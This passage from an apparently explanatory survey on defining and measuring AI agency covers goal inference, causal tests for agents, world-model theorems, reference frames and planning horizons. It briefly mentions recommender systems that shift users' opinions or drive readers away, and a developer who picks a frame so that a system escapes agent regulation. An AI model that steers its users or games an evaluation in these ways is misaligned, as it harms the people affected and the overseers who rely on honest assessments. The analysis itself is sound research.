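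Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide whatever produces a policy into a *reward function* R, which encodes the goal, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the system's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the policy π looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

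Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner could ignore its input and always return π. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three simple pairs of this uninformative kind:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
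- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In the first pair the system has no goal, in the second it maximises reward one step at a time, and in the third it acts against its own reward. All three behave identically in every situation, so even an observer who has seen everything the system would ever do can't tell them apart from behaviour alone. This directly affects the horizon criterion, because the behaviour might also come from a system that looks many steps ahead.

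Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits determines π, and a few extra lines of code turn π into one of the three uninformative pairs. Those pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length.

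They conclude that observers have to make assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that people must share such assumptions because they often agree about what others want. Levine notes that a trained AI system often does not adopt its training reward as its goal, especially when its surroundings differ from those in training, so observers cannot simply assume that the reward is the goal. An observer who already knows a system's goal can sometimes learn its beliefs by changing its environment.

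### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what something will do: reasoning from its mechanism (the *physical stance*) and treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). People find the physical stance more useful for a falling stone and the intentional stance for an animal. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes's rule to calculate which kind of explanation a system's behaviour supports.

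Suppose an object makes ten moves on a grid, each north, south, east or west. If it moves at random, any particular path has probability 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. The rival hypothesis is that it is heading for one of 25 goals, all equally likely beforehand, and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time. If every move it makes is the single best one for one of the goals, and the path fits no other goal, the path's probability under this hypothesis is 1/25 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.014. That is about 14,600 times its probability under random movement.

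But if all ten moves were to the east, an obvious mechanical explanation is that the object always goes east. For a fair comparison with the goal hypothesis, the observer should also allow for objects that always go north, south or west. Suppose that these four devices are equally likely and that each follows its rule 90 per cent of the time, otherwise moving in one of the other three directions at random. The straight path then has a probability of 1/4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.087. This is about six times as probable as under the goal hypothesis, mainly because there are only four devices but 25 goals.

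Now suppose a wall blocks the way and the object goes two squares east, two north, four east and two south. The goal hypothesis still gives this path a probability of about 0.014, provided each step again has a single best move. A device that always goes east would have to depart from its rule four times. The probability under the four devices falls to about 0.00000016, so the path is roughly 85,000 times more probable under the goal hypothesis. But a device that follows walls might give the path a much higher probability, so the conclusion always depends on which mechanisms the observer has thought of.

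The method in *Agents and Devices* has the same structure:

1. List the possible devices, each of which is a rule that gives probabilities for the next output from the history so far. Average the probability that they assign to the observed behaviour, weighting each device by how plausible it was beforehand. Call the result M_d.
2. List the possible goals. For each one, work out the best actions and assume that an agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε, where ε is an unknown error rate. Average over the goals and error rates in the same way to get M_g.
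3. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls. The goals were four coloured balloons on the grid. A device's next move depended on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better, and each one-point difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

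| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
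| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

These verdicts mostly match common sense, and the third shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The fifth depends on the modelling choice to let agents change goals along the way, which gives an agent score of 30.3. Without that option the score is 92.1, and the device explanation scores better. The random path counts as a device only because the method has no third category.

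The experimenters chose the paths themselves, so the experiment tested whether the method's verdicts were sensible rather than whether it could detect planning inside a program. The experiment also used only four goals. Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable device, giving shorter programs more weight. But one such program would compute the best route to a goal, so the agent explanation could never be favoured by more than a fixed margin, set by that program's length. They suggest also penalising slower programs, which weakens this effect. They regard the result as always subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. They discuss a thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

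### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues also build on Dennett, but they compare a goal with random behaviour rather than with a mechanism. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, and it works as follows:

1. Choose which of the system's actions to examine and a utility function that the system might be maximising.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how competent it is.
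3. Pick the policy from this set that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score that completely random behaviour would get as a prediction.

In a setting where the state is visible, a single number β indexes the policies in step 2. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β increases it comes closer to always choosing the best action. In the notation used earlier, the measure is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ_t (log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|))]

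where π_β is the predicting policy and |A| is the number of actions available.

Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves to one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is also 80 per cent, with an average log-probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess averages log 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0. One that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it.

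Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the result, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. In practice, a small neural network can represent the class, and a search for the best function in it gives a lower limit on the true score.

Two experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without entering a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it one square further up 30 per cent of the time. It gets 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

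The first experiment added increasing amounts of randomness to a policy. With random moves at a rate of 0.1, the policy scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that the search found. These scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at a rate of 0.5, and both were close to zero at 0.9. The scores should fall as randomness increases, but the gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is large. It may arise because random moves near the cliff lose a lot of reward, so a policy that makes them looks much less competent by the true reward than by a function fitted to its behaviour.

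In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies can do it. The score for the best-fitting function stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted their behaviour better. An observer who relied on this measure would have concluded that the system had a more specific goal than the one it was optimal for.

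The choice of variables can bring the triviality problem back. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the variable the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. To calculate MEG, the observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough.

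Comparing a system with random behaviour also has the drawback that very simple objects can get high scores. An object that always goes east behaves very differently from a random one, so it would score highly for the goal of getting as far east as possible. The method in *Agents and Devices* would probably class it as a device. A thermostat that always made the single best choice for keeping a room at 20 degrees would get the maximum MEG, while Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline. Bridgman might have said that the two methods measure different concepts, and a definition that requires a system to "maximise expected utility" has to specify which one applies.

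### Active inference

Some neuroscientists describe agents without giving them a separate utility function. In *active inference*, as Levine presents it, an agent has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds the cold surprising and does something about it. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*:

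F(π) = Σ_t E[−log g(o_t)] − Σ_t I(s_t; o_t)

The first sum is how surprising the agent expects its observations to be under the goal distribution. I(s_t; o_t) is how much information the agent expects an observation to give about the hidden state of the world.

If the utility of a history is the sum of log g(o_t) over its steps, then minimising the first sum is the same as maximising expected utility. The second sum is a bonus for learning. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser looks for information only when its planning shows that the information will be useful, which can take a great deal of computation. Valuing information directly is a substitute that takes less computation. The basic difficulty remains for an outside observer, because someone still has to restrict which goal distributions are allowed. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence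 Assessments*, uses the same tradition to define agency as a balance between curiosity and control, but concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

### A dispute about bounded agents

Real systems have limited computing power, so none maximises expected utility exactly over a complicated world. In 2026 researchers argued about whether this calls for a different theory. Cole Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026) objected to the slogan in its title, which is common in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. Wyeth thought it about 65 per cent likely that "confused" was the wrong description. He argued that statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and that agency may be like biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms.

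One critic replied that the confusion lies in the existing theory. The critic argued that the anomalies and limitations of expected utility maximisation suggest that a much better theory remains to be found, just as problems in physics before Einstein pointed towards relativity. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but he saw no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for bounded ones. He added that different models might suit different aspects of bounded agents' behaviour.

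The critics also argued that a good theory of bounded agents should become the theory of unbounded agents as the bound is lifted. Wyeth correctly pointed out that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that this doesn't show one exists. The critics expect one mainly because science has often found a better theory where an old one failed, and it is hard to know whether agency will follow that pattern.

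Another participant asked whether anyone could rule out, on theoretical grounds, that physics itself is an agent that optimises for paths of least action. This is the triviality problem again, since many physical laws can be restated as a system minimising some quantity. Wyeth regards agents as an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning towards narrow targets, and does not think they have a natural sharp definition. When a commenter gave him a list of cases, he called a thermostat a very weak agent or not an agent at all, and said that evolution was not one. He counted a Claude language model as an agent both on its own and inside an agentic workflow, whereas Foster's definition would include only the second.

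## Can changing the environment reveal an agent?

A system's behaviour in one environment is consistent with many goals, since every policy maximises some utility function. An observer can learn more by changing what the system's actions do and seeing whether its policy changes too. Zachary Kenton and colleagues use this idea in *Discovering Agents* to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

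The definition is meant to exclude systems that do the right thing by accident. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

### The test, step by step

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so 25 per cent of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

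The diagram for this example has two rows. The lower row has three variables joined by arrows, D → X → U. D is the mouse's decision, X is the square where it ends up, and U is whether it gets the cheese. The upper row has a *mechanism* for each variable, the rule for how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the chance of slipping, and Ũ is the chance that the cheese is on the right. An *intervention* sets a variable or a mechanism from outside. The observer uses interventions to find out whether any arrows run from the other mechanisms to D̃.

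1. Let the mouse learn under the original settings. Going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30 per cent of the time, so a competent mouse goes right.
2. Change only X̃, so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time. Going left now gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the mouse switches to going left, draw an arrow from X̃ to D̃.
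3. Restore the ice and change only Ũ, so that the cheese is usually on the left. If the mouse switches again, draw an arrow from Ũ to D̃.
4. Hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
5. Carry the mouse to a random square whatever it decides, and move the cheese. If its policy still changes, the change can't be for the sake of the policy's effects, and D doesn't count as a decision.

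Each change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, does not test whether the mouse is an agent.

The same method can separate a system's aims from its side effects. Suppose a program that recommends videos also shifts its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues regard this influence as goal-directed if the program would recommend different videos when users' opinions responded differently to them.

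They prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent in the system must choose optimally after every intervention, and the observer must be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic rule. The proof would not cover a real mouse that adapted slowly or clumsily. The procedure also makes mistakes when two agents share a goal. For example, it would treat a person and a robot helper as one agent.

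### Rewiring a thermostat

Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room falls to 19, it switches the air conditioner on, the room cools further, and the air conditioner stays on. In the mouse diagram's terms, D is the thermostat's output, X is what the attached machine does, and U is how close the room stays to 20 degrees. The rewiring changes X̃ and reverses the best policy, but the thermostat keeps its old rule. There is therefore no arrow from X̃ to D̃, and the thermostat is not an agent under this definition.

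The observer has to look at the thermostat's rule as well as its output. After the rewiring, the thermostat follows the same rule in a colder room, so its output stays on for longer, which could look like a response to the rewiring.

Continued success doesn't prove adaptation either. If something made *E. coli* swim backwards, its usual rule for swimming and tumbling would still take it towards food, because the rule responds only to whether the food concentration is rising. An intervention can reveal adaptation only if it changes which policy is best.

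### When does the adaptation have to happen?

If the thermostat's designers had known that customers would connect it to air conditioners, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. For the same reason, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the frozen policy. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the difference as one of timescale. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat within a minute, whereas a species might need thousands of years to evolve thicker fur.

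For a trained network, the verdict depends on which timescale counts:

- **Design.** If adaptation by designers counts, almost every artefact passes when taken together with its makers. Even the welding arm that repeats twelve fixed movements would pass, because its engineers would have programmed other movements for a different car. The test then excludes little except natural objects.
- **Training.** If only training counts, the network and its training process pass together. Checking this means retraining the network in the altered environment, which is expensive for a large model, and the result describes a process that may have ended before anyone used the product.
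- **Running.** If the system has to adapt while it runs, a network that maps each observation to a fixed response fails. A language model in a harness may pass, even though its weights never change.

Suppose a coding agent has to free disk space, but someone has altered the delete command so that it only moves files to another folder. The agent might see that the disk is still full, investigate, and use a different command. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues think language models probably belong in Dennett's highest class of adaptive agents, those that learn from others, partly because people can teach them in a prompt.

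But the coding agent's policy may not have changed. The agent assigns the same probability as before to each action after each history, and only the history is new. The same is true of an improved thermostat that detects when its output is cooling the room and reverses its rule. Whether the policy changed depends on whether the observer defined it over the latest observation or over the whole history. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, makes the related objection that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

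Adaptation while running is the most useful of these standards for assessing a deployed system, because it concerns that system itself. Failing this standard is not evidence of safety, because a frozen policy can pursue a harmful result very effectively as long as its environment stays the way it was in training.

### What a robust agent has to know

A system that keeps succeeding as its environment changes in many ways seems to need some knowledge of how the environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent whose decision is scored by a known utility function. The observer makes *local interventions*, each of which replaces the value of one variable with a function of that value, such as a constant or, for a yes-or-no variable, the opposite value. The observer can also mix interventions at random.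 The agent is told which change is in force. Its *regret*, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

If the agent has no regret under any mixture of these interventions, its policies determine the complete causal graph of everything that influences its utility, and all the probabilities in it. If its regret is never more than δ, they determine an approximate model, which may omit some weak causal links. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can use it to find policies with low regret.

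The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a simplified version of an example from Levine, a doctor chooses between two treatments. Treatment B cures 30 per cent of patients. Treatment A works only on patients with a certain hidden condition, and the observer wants to know how often the doctor expects it to cure them. The observer varies the share of patients who have the condition. If the doctor switches from B to A when the share passes 50 per cent, the doctor is acting as if A cures 60 per cent of those patients, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Richens and Everitt repeat this method until they have every probability in the model.

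The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems, which leaves out finely balanced cases where a variable has no effect on expected utility. It also requires that the best policy depend on the environment. The most important restriction is that the decision can't affect the environmental variables that determine the utility. The theorem therefore covers tasks such as classifying images but not the thermostat, whose output changes the temperature it controls. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with an extension to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. The agent must still have low regret under interventions on every variable, which is a severe requirement. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal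 model.

### Goals with many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result in *General agents contain world models*, but there the environment stays fixed and the observer changes the goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is now a failure rate. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

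|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose that pressing a button brings a lift 80 per cent of the time. For a perfect agent and sequences of 101 sub-goals, the formula guarantees an estimate of this probability to within about 0.057. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often, the same guarantee requires sequences of 1,001 sub-goals. Even an unreliable agent has to reflect its environment accurately if it can handle very long goals.

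The observer gets the estimate by giving the agent a choice between two goals. The agent has to press the button 20 times, and it chooses at the start whether to aim for the lift to come at most k times or more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it chose. A perfect agent aims for "more than k" when k is 15 and "at most k" when k is 16, so the observer can infer that the lift comes about 16 times in 20.

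The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent with 101 sub-goals might give an estimate that is wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. A system could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still have no useful knowledge of a rare but disastrous accident.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, whose probabilities don't change, and in which every state is reachable from every other. The cleaning robot's working day breaks the last condition, because the robot can't reach any other state once its battery is flat. The agent must also be deterministic. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion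 to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens, Abel and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals it must reach on the next step even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities. This gives some theoretical support to the horizon criterion's cut-off of more than one step, since only goals that take more steps require a world-model.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The second extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, with no time limit, an agent can pursue the goals in the proof optimally by making the right first choice and then moving at random. Cifuentes points out that the goals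 refer to hidden states, so the agent can reach one without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world.

### Why the theorems don't show what is inside

Both results concern what an observer can work out from a policy. A railway timetable and a map together determine the average speed of every train, even if nobody has calculated it. In the same way, a policy can determine a world-model that the system never stores or uses. Levine notes that the causal theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model. Richens, Abel and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

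An observer would extract the same model from a planner and a lookup table with the same policy, so telling them apart requires examining their computation.

The extraction can also miss knowledge that a system has. An agent might understand its environment well but plan badly, and so fail too often for the theorem to apply.

### Four conditions that depend on the observer

The main objection to the causal test is that its result depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. If the observer left the cheese out of the diagram, the test would identify the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and Abel and colleagues argue that agency in general depends on such choices.

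Abel and colleagues start from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in *Defining Agency* (2009) with living things in mind. An agent has to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, and regulate its interaction with the environment according to norms, such as a cell's need to keep itself going. Barandiaran and colleagues consider even very simple precursors of cells to be genuine agents. Abel and colleagues split the condition about norms into having goals or norms and adapting behaviour to meet them. They argue that each of the four conditions requires the observer to make a choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

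A thermostat shows how these choices can change the verdict.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | A frame that favours agency | A frame that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | The boundary goes around the sensor and switch | The boundary goes around the whole house, so the thermostat is only a part |
| Source of action | Which causes to include | The model starts with the thermostat's reading | The model includes the person who sets the dial |
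| Norms | What makes a goal meaningful | Any goal that predicts the output counts | The goal has to predict better than a simple mechanism does |
| Adaptation | Which changes count | Switching on and off counts | Only a change of rule counts |

Abel and colleagues support the first condition with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person feeling their way with a stick could reasonably count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the world. For the second condition, they compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball, which moves using energy from elsewhere. Norms are the hardest to pin down, because even a rock could have the "goal" of convincing observers that it is a rock. On adaptation, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

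Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have not formally defined a frame or given a formal proof. The examples show that frames matter in some cases, but not that every system's status changes from one reasonable frame to another. A person would count as an agent in most frames anyone would want to use, but not all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, for example, describe a Mr Jones who waters his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

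### Agents without a sharp boundary

Choosing the boundary is harder for real systems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game with a robot acting in the physical world. The player affects the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen. The robot is part of the world it acts on. It has no well-defined channels for input and output, it is smaller than its environment, it can modify itself, and it is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it. Standard theories of rational agents mostly describe something like the video-game player.

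A language model in a harness is embedded in this sense. It may be able to edit its notes, instructions or the code of its tools, so an action on the environment can also change the policy that chooses later actions. An observer who alters the instructions file has to decide whether the file is part of the agent or the environment before they can say which one they intervened on.

Copies raise a similar difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether one robot controls both sets of actions depends on where it draws the boundary around itself. What counts as an AI model's "self" matters even more for the replication criterion.

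Embedding also limits how far the world-model theorems apply. The multi-step theorem takes the lists of states and actions as given, and the policy is not part of either. An agent that is part of its own environment can't hold an accurate, detailed model of the whole environment, because the model would have to fit inside the agent.

### Does frame-dependence defeat an operational definition?

Frame-dependence doesn't make agency unmeasurable, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and people measure it all the time. But a physicist can convert a speed measured from a platform into the speed measured from a train, while nobody has a rule for converting a verdict on agency from one frame to another. Two laboratories that use different frames may therefore be measuring different things, as Bridgman would have warned.

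Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong when the observer has a purpose. A security team that can only shut down whole machines has good reason to draw the boundary around everything that runs on a machine rather than around the last few layers of a network. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour, but they leave open which principles for that choice are defensible.

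The more practical danger is that someone chooses a frame to get the verdict they want. A developer hoping to avoid a rule about AI agents could define the system as the frozen network without its harness, then report that it doesn't adapt. An operational definition should therefore specify the frame before testing begins. In disputed cases, testers should repeat the test in several reasonable frames and report any differences in the results.

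For the coding agent that has to free some disk space, a sufficiently precise frame might be:

- **Boundary:** the model, the harness and the agent's saved notes are inside, and all other files and programs are outside.
- **Variables:** the command that the agent chooses, what the command does to the disk, and whether the task succeeds.
- **Change:** the delete command moves files to another folder on the same disk.
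- **Time allowed:** 50 calls to the model, with no retraining.
- **Pass:** the agent switches to a command that does free space, and doesn't switch in a control run where the task needs no extra space.

The agent might pass this test but fail it if the boundary were drawn around the network alone. The context would then be part of the environment, and the network's response to each context would never change. Each result would be correct for its own frame.

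## How many steps ahead must an agent look?

Read literally, the horizon criterion is easy to meet, because a system looks more than one step ahead if it gives later results any weight at all. The number of steps also depends on how an observer divides up time. Some proposals for regulating AI focus instead on systems with a long horizon. Defining agency this way would exclude many animals that most people would call agents.

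### Finite, indefinite and infinite horizons

Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Design Space*, sort agents by how far ahead they plan:

- A *non-planning* agent doesn't consider the future when it decides what to do.
- A *finite-horizon* planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead. A doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient plans for two steps, the test and the treatment. An agent that looks only one step ahead is *greedy* or *myopic*.
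- An *indefinite-horizon* planner looks a finite number of steps ahead but doesn't know the number beforehand. A robot on its way to a room may not know how many moves the trip will take, and its plan ignores anything after it arrives.
- An *infinite-horizon* planner plans to go on forever. The part of a walking robot that keeps it upright can't stop once the robot is stable, because the robot would then fall over.

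One machine can have several horizons at once. A delivery robot might keep its balance indefinitely, carry a cup of coffee until it reaches the right person, and plan its errands over a fixed number of hours. Anyone measuring the robot's horizon has to specify which of these tasks they mean.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning usually makes rewards count for less the later they arrive, instead of cutting them off at a fixed point. Training then aims to maximise the expected value of

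G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives a reward of 3 two steps later, with no other rewards. With a discount factor of γ, the later reward is worth 3γ² now, so the system chooses it only if 3γ² exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.58. At γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.75, so the system takes the immediate reward.

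A system that takes the immediate reward of 1 may still value later rewards. If the later reward rises from 3 to 5, it is worth 1.25 at γ = 0.5, and the system switches. A system with γ = 0 would never switch. Raising the later reward is a simple test for the horizon criterion, provided that the observer knows what the system finds rewarding. The test is very easy to pass, because even a system with γ = 0.01 switches once the later reward exceeds 10,000.

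Researchers often convert γ into an *effective horizon* of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step forever. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of γ = 0.99, with an effective horizon of about 100 steps. This is only a rule of thumb, since rewards from step 100 onwards still carry 37 per cent of the total weight. The system would give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 3 up to 109 steps away, or 30 up to 338 steps away.

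*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) uses a different rule, γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where γ is the discount factor and h is the horizon length in steps. Under this rule, γ = 0.99 corresponds to 199 steps. Two laboratories could therefore report horizons that differ by about a factor of two for systems with the same discount factor.

### How long is a step?

Suppose a system can take a reward of 1 now or wait two minutes for a reward of 3. If its discount factor γ is 0.6 per step and each step lasts a minute, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.6² = 1.08 now, so the system waits. If the system makes a decision every 30 seconds instead, the two minutes contain four steps. The later reward is then worth 3 × 0.6⁴ = 0.39, so the system takes the immediate reward. Its designer could restore the original preference by raising γ to √0.6, or about 0.77.

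Holme and colleagues trained neural networks to control fuel injection in a simulated engine. They varied the time between decisions from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time, and adjusted the discount factor γ so that the effective horizon was always 10 units. A controller that acted every 0.25 units had a horizon of 40 steps, while one that acted every 8 units had a horizon of 1.25 steps, although both took account of the same stretch of the future.

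Stating the horizon in seconds accounts for the length of each step. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this for OpenAI's system for playing a team video game. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about 180 seconds. With one step a day, the same γ would give a horizon of nearly four years. When the researchers resumed training with longer horizons, the system won more games, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

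For a language model in a harness, a step might be a piece of text, a command or a whole task. A model that looks no further than its current task is myopic if a step is a task, but it may look thousands of steps ahead if a step is a piece of text.

### Objectives, lookahead and effects

People use "long-horizon" for at least three properties of a system. The horizon of its training objective is how far ahead rewards count during training. The depth of its lookahead is how many future steps it represents while choosing an action. The duration of its effects is how long its actions affect the world. The "time horizon" that AI evaluators report is a different property, the length of task a system can complete.

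An agent trained on long-term rewards can learn habits that bring rewards many steps later, even if it doesn't look ahead when it acts. In the engine experiments, the controller is a neural network that maps each observation directly to an action. A second network estimates future rewards to help train the first. The controller can therefore act in ways that bring rewards 40 steps later without running an explicit search. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes how a language-model agent could acquire a similar habit. The agent would first search for a good series of steps, and the model would then be trained further to produce the whole series at once.

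A program can also search many steps ahead when its training objective covers only one. Suppose a program looks at a chess position, predicts who will win, and immediately receives a reward if its prediction matches the known result. It may search twenty moves ahead to make that prediction.

A system trained one step at a time can still have lasting effects, including on its own later inputs. A news recommender might learn only from whether each reader clicks on the present story, but if its choices drive some readers away, it will have a different audience next month. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. A myopic algorithm can hide an incentive to change the audience, but the audience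 may change anyway. It is hard to check whether training has hidden the incentive, since a system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. The researchers therefore used extremely simple environments, where they could be confident that a system would pursue any revealed incentive.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* describes systems trained with long horizons on a task that required no planning. At each step, the system labelled a handwritten digit and received an immediate reward if it was right. The next digit was random, so no answer affected any later reward. The researchers varied the discount factor γ to give horizons from 1 to 256 steps.

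How far a system looks ahead doesn't determine how much it affects the world. A simple computer worm can spread for years without looking ahead, while a chess program may search twenty moves ahead without ever moving a piece.

The horizon criterion concerns what a system's choices maximise while it runs, and none of the three properties is enough to determine that. In normal conditions, a habit may produce the same actions as a far-sighted planner. If an observer moves the pay-off, the planner changes its actions but the habit continues, at least until more training alters it. A test for the horizon criterion must therefore include changed conditions, much like the causal test for agency.

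### DeepMind's work on myopic training

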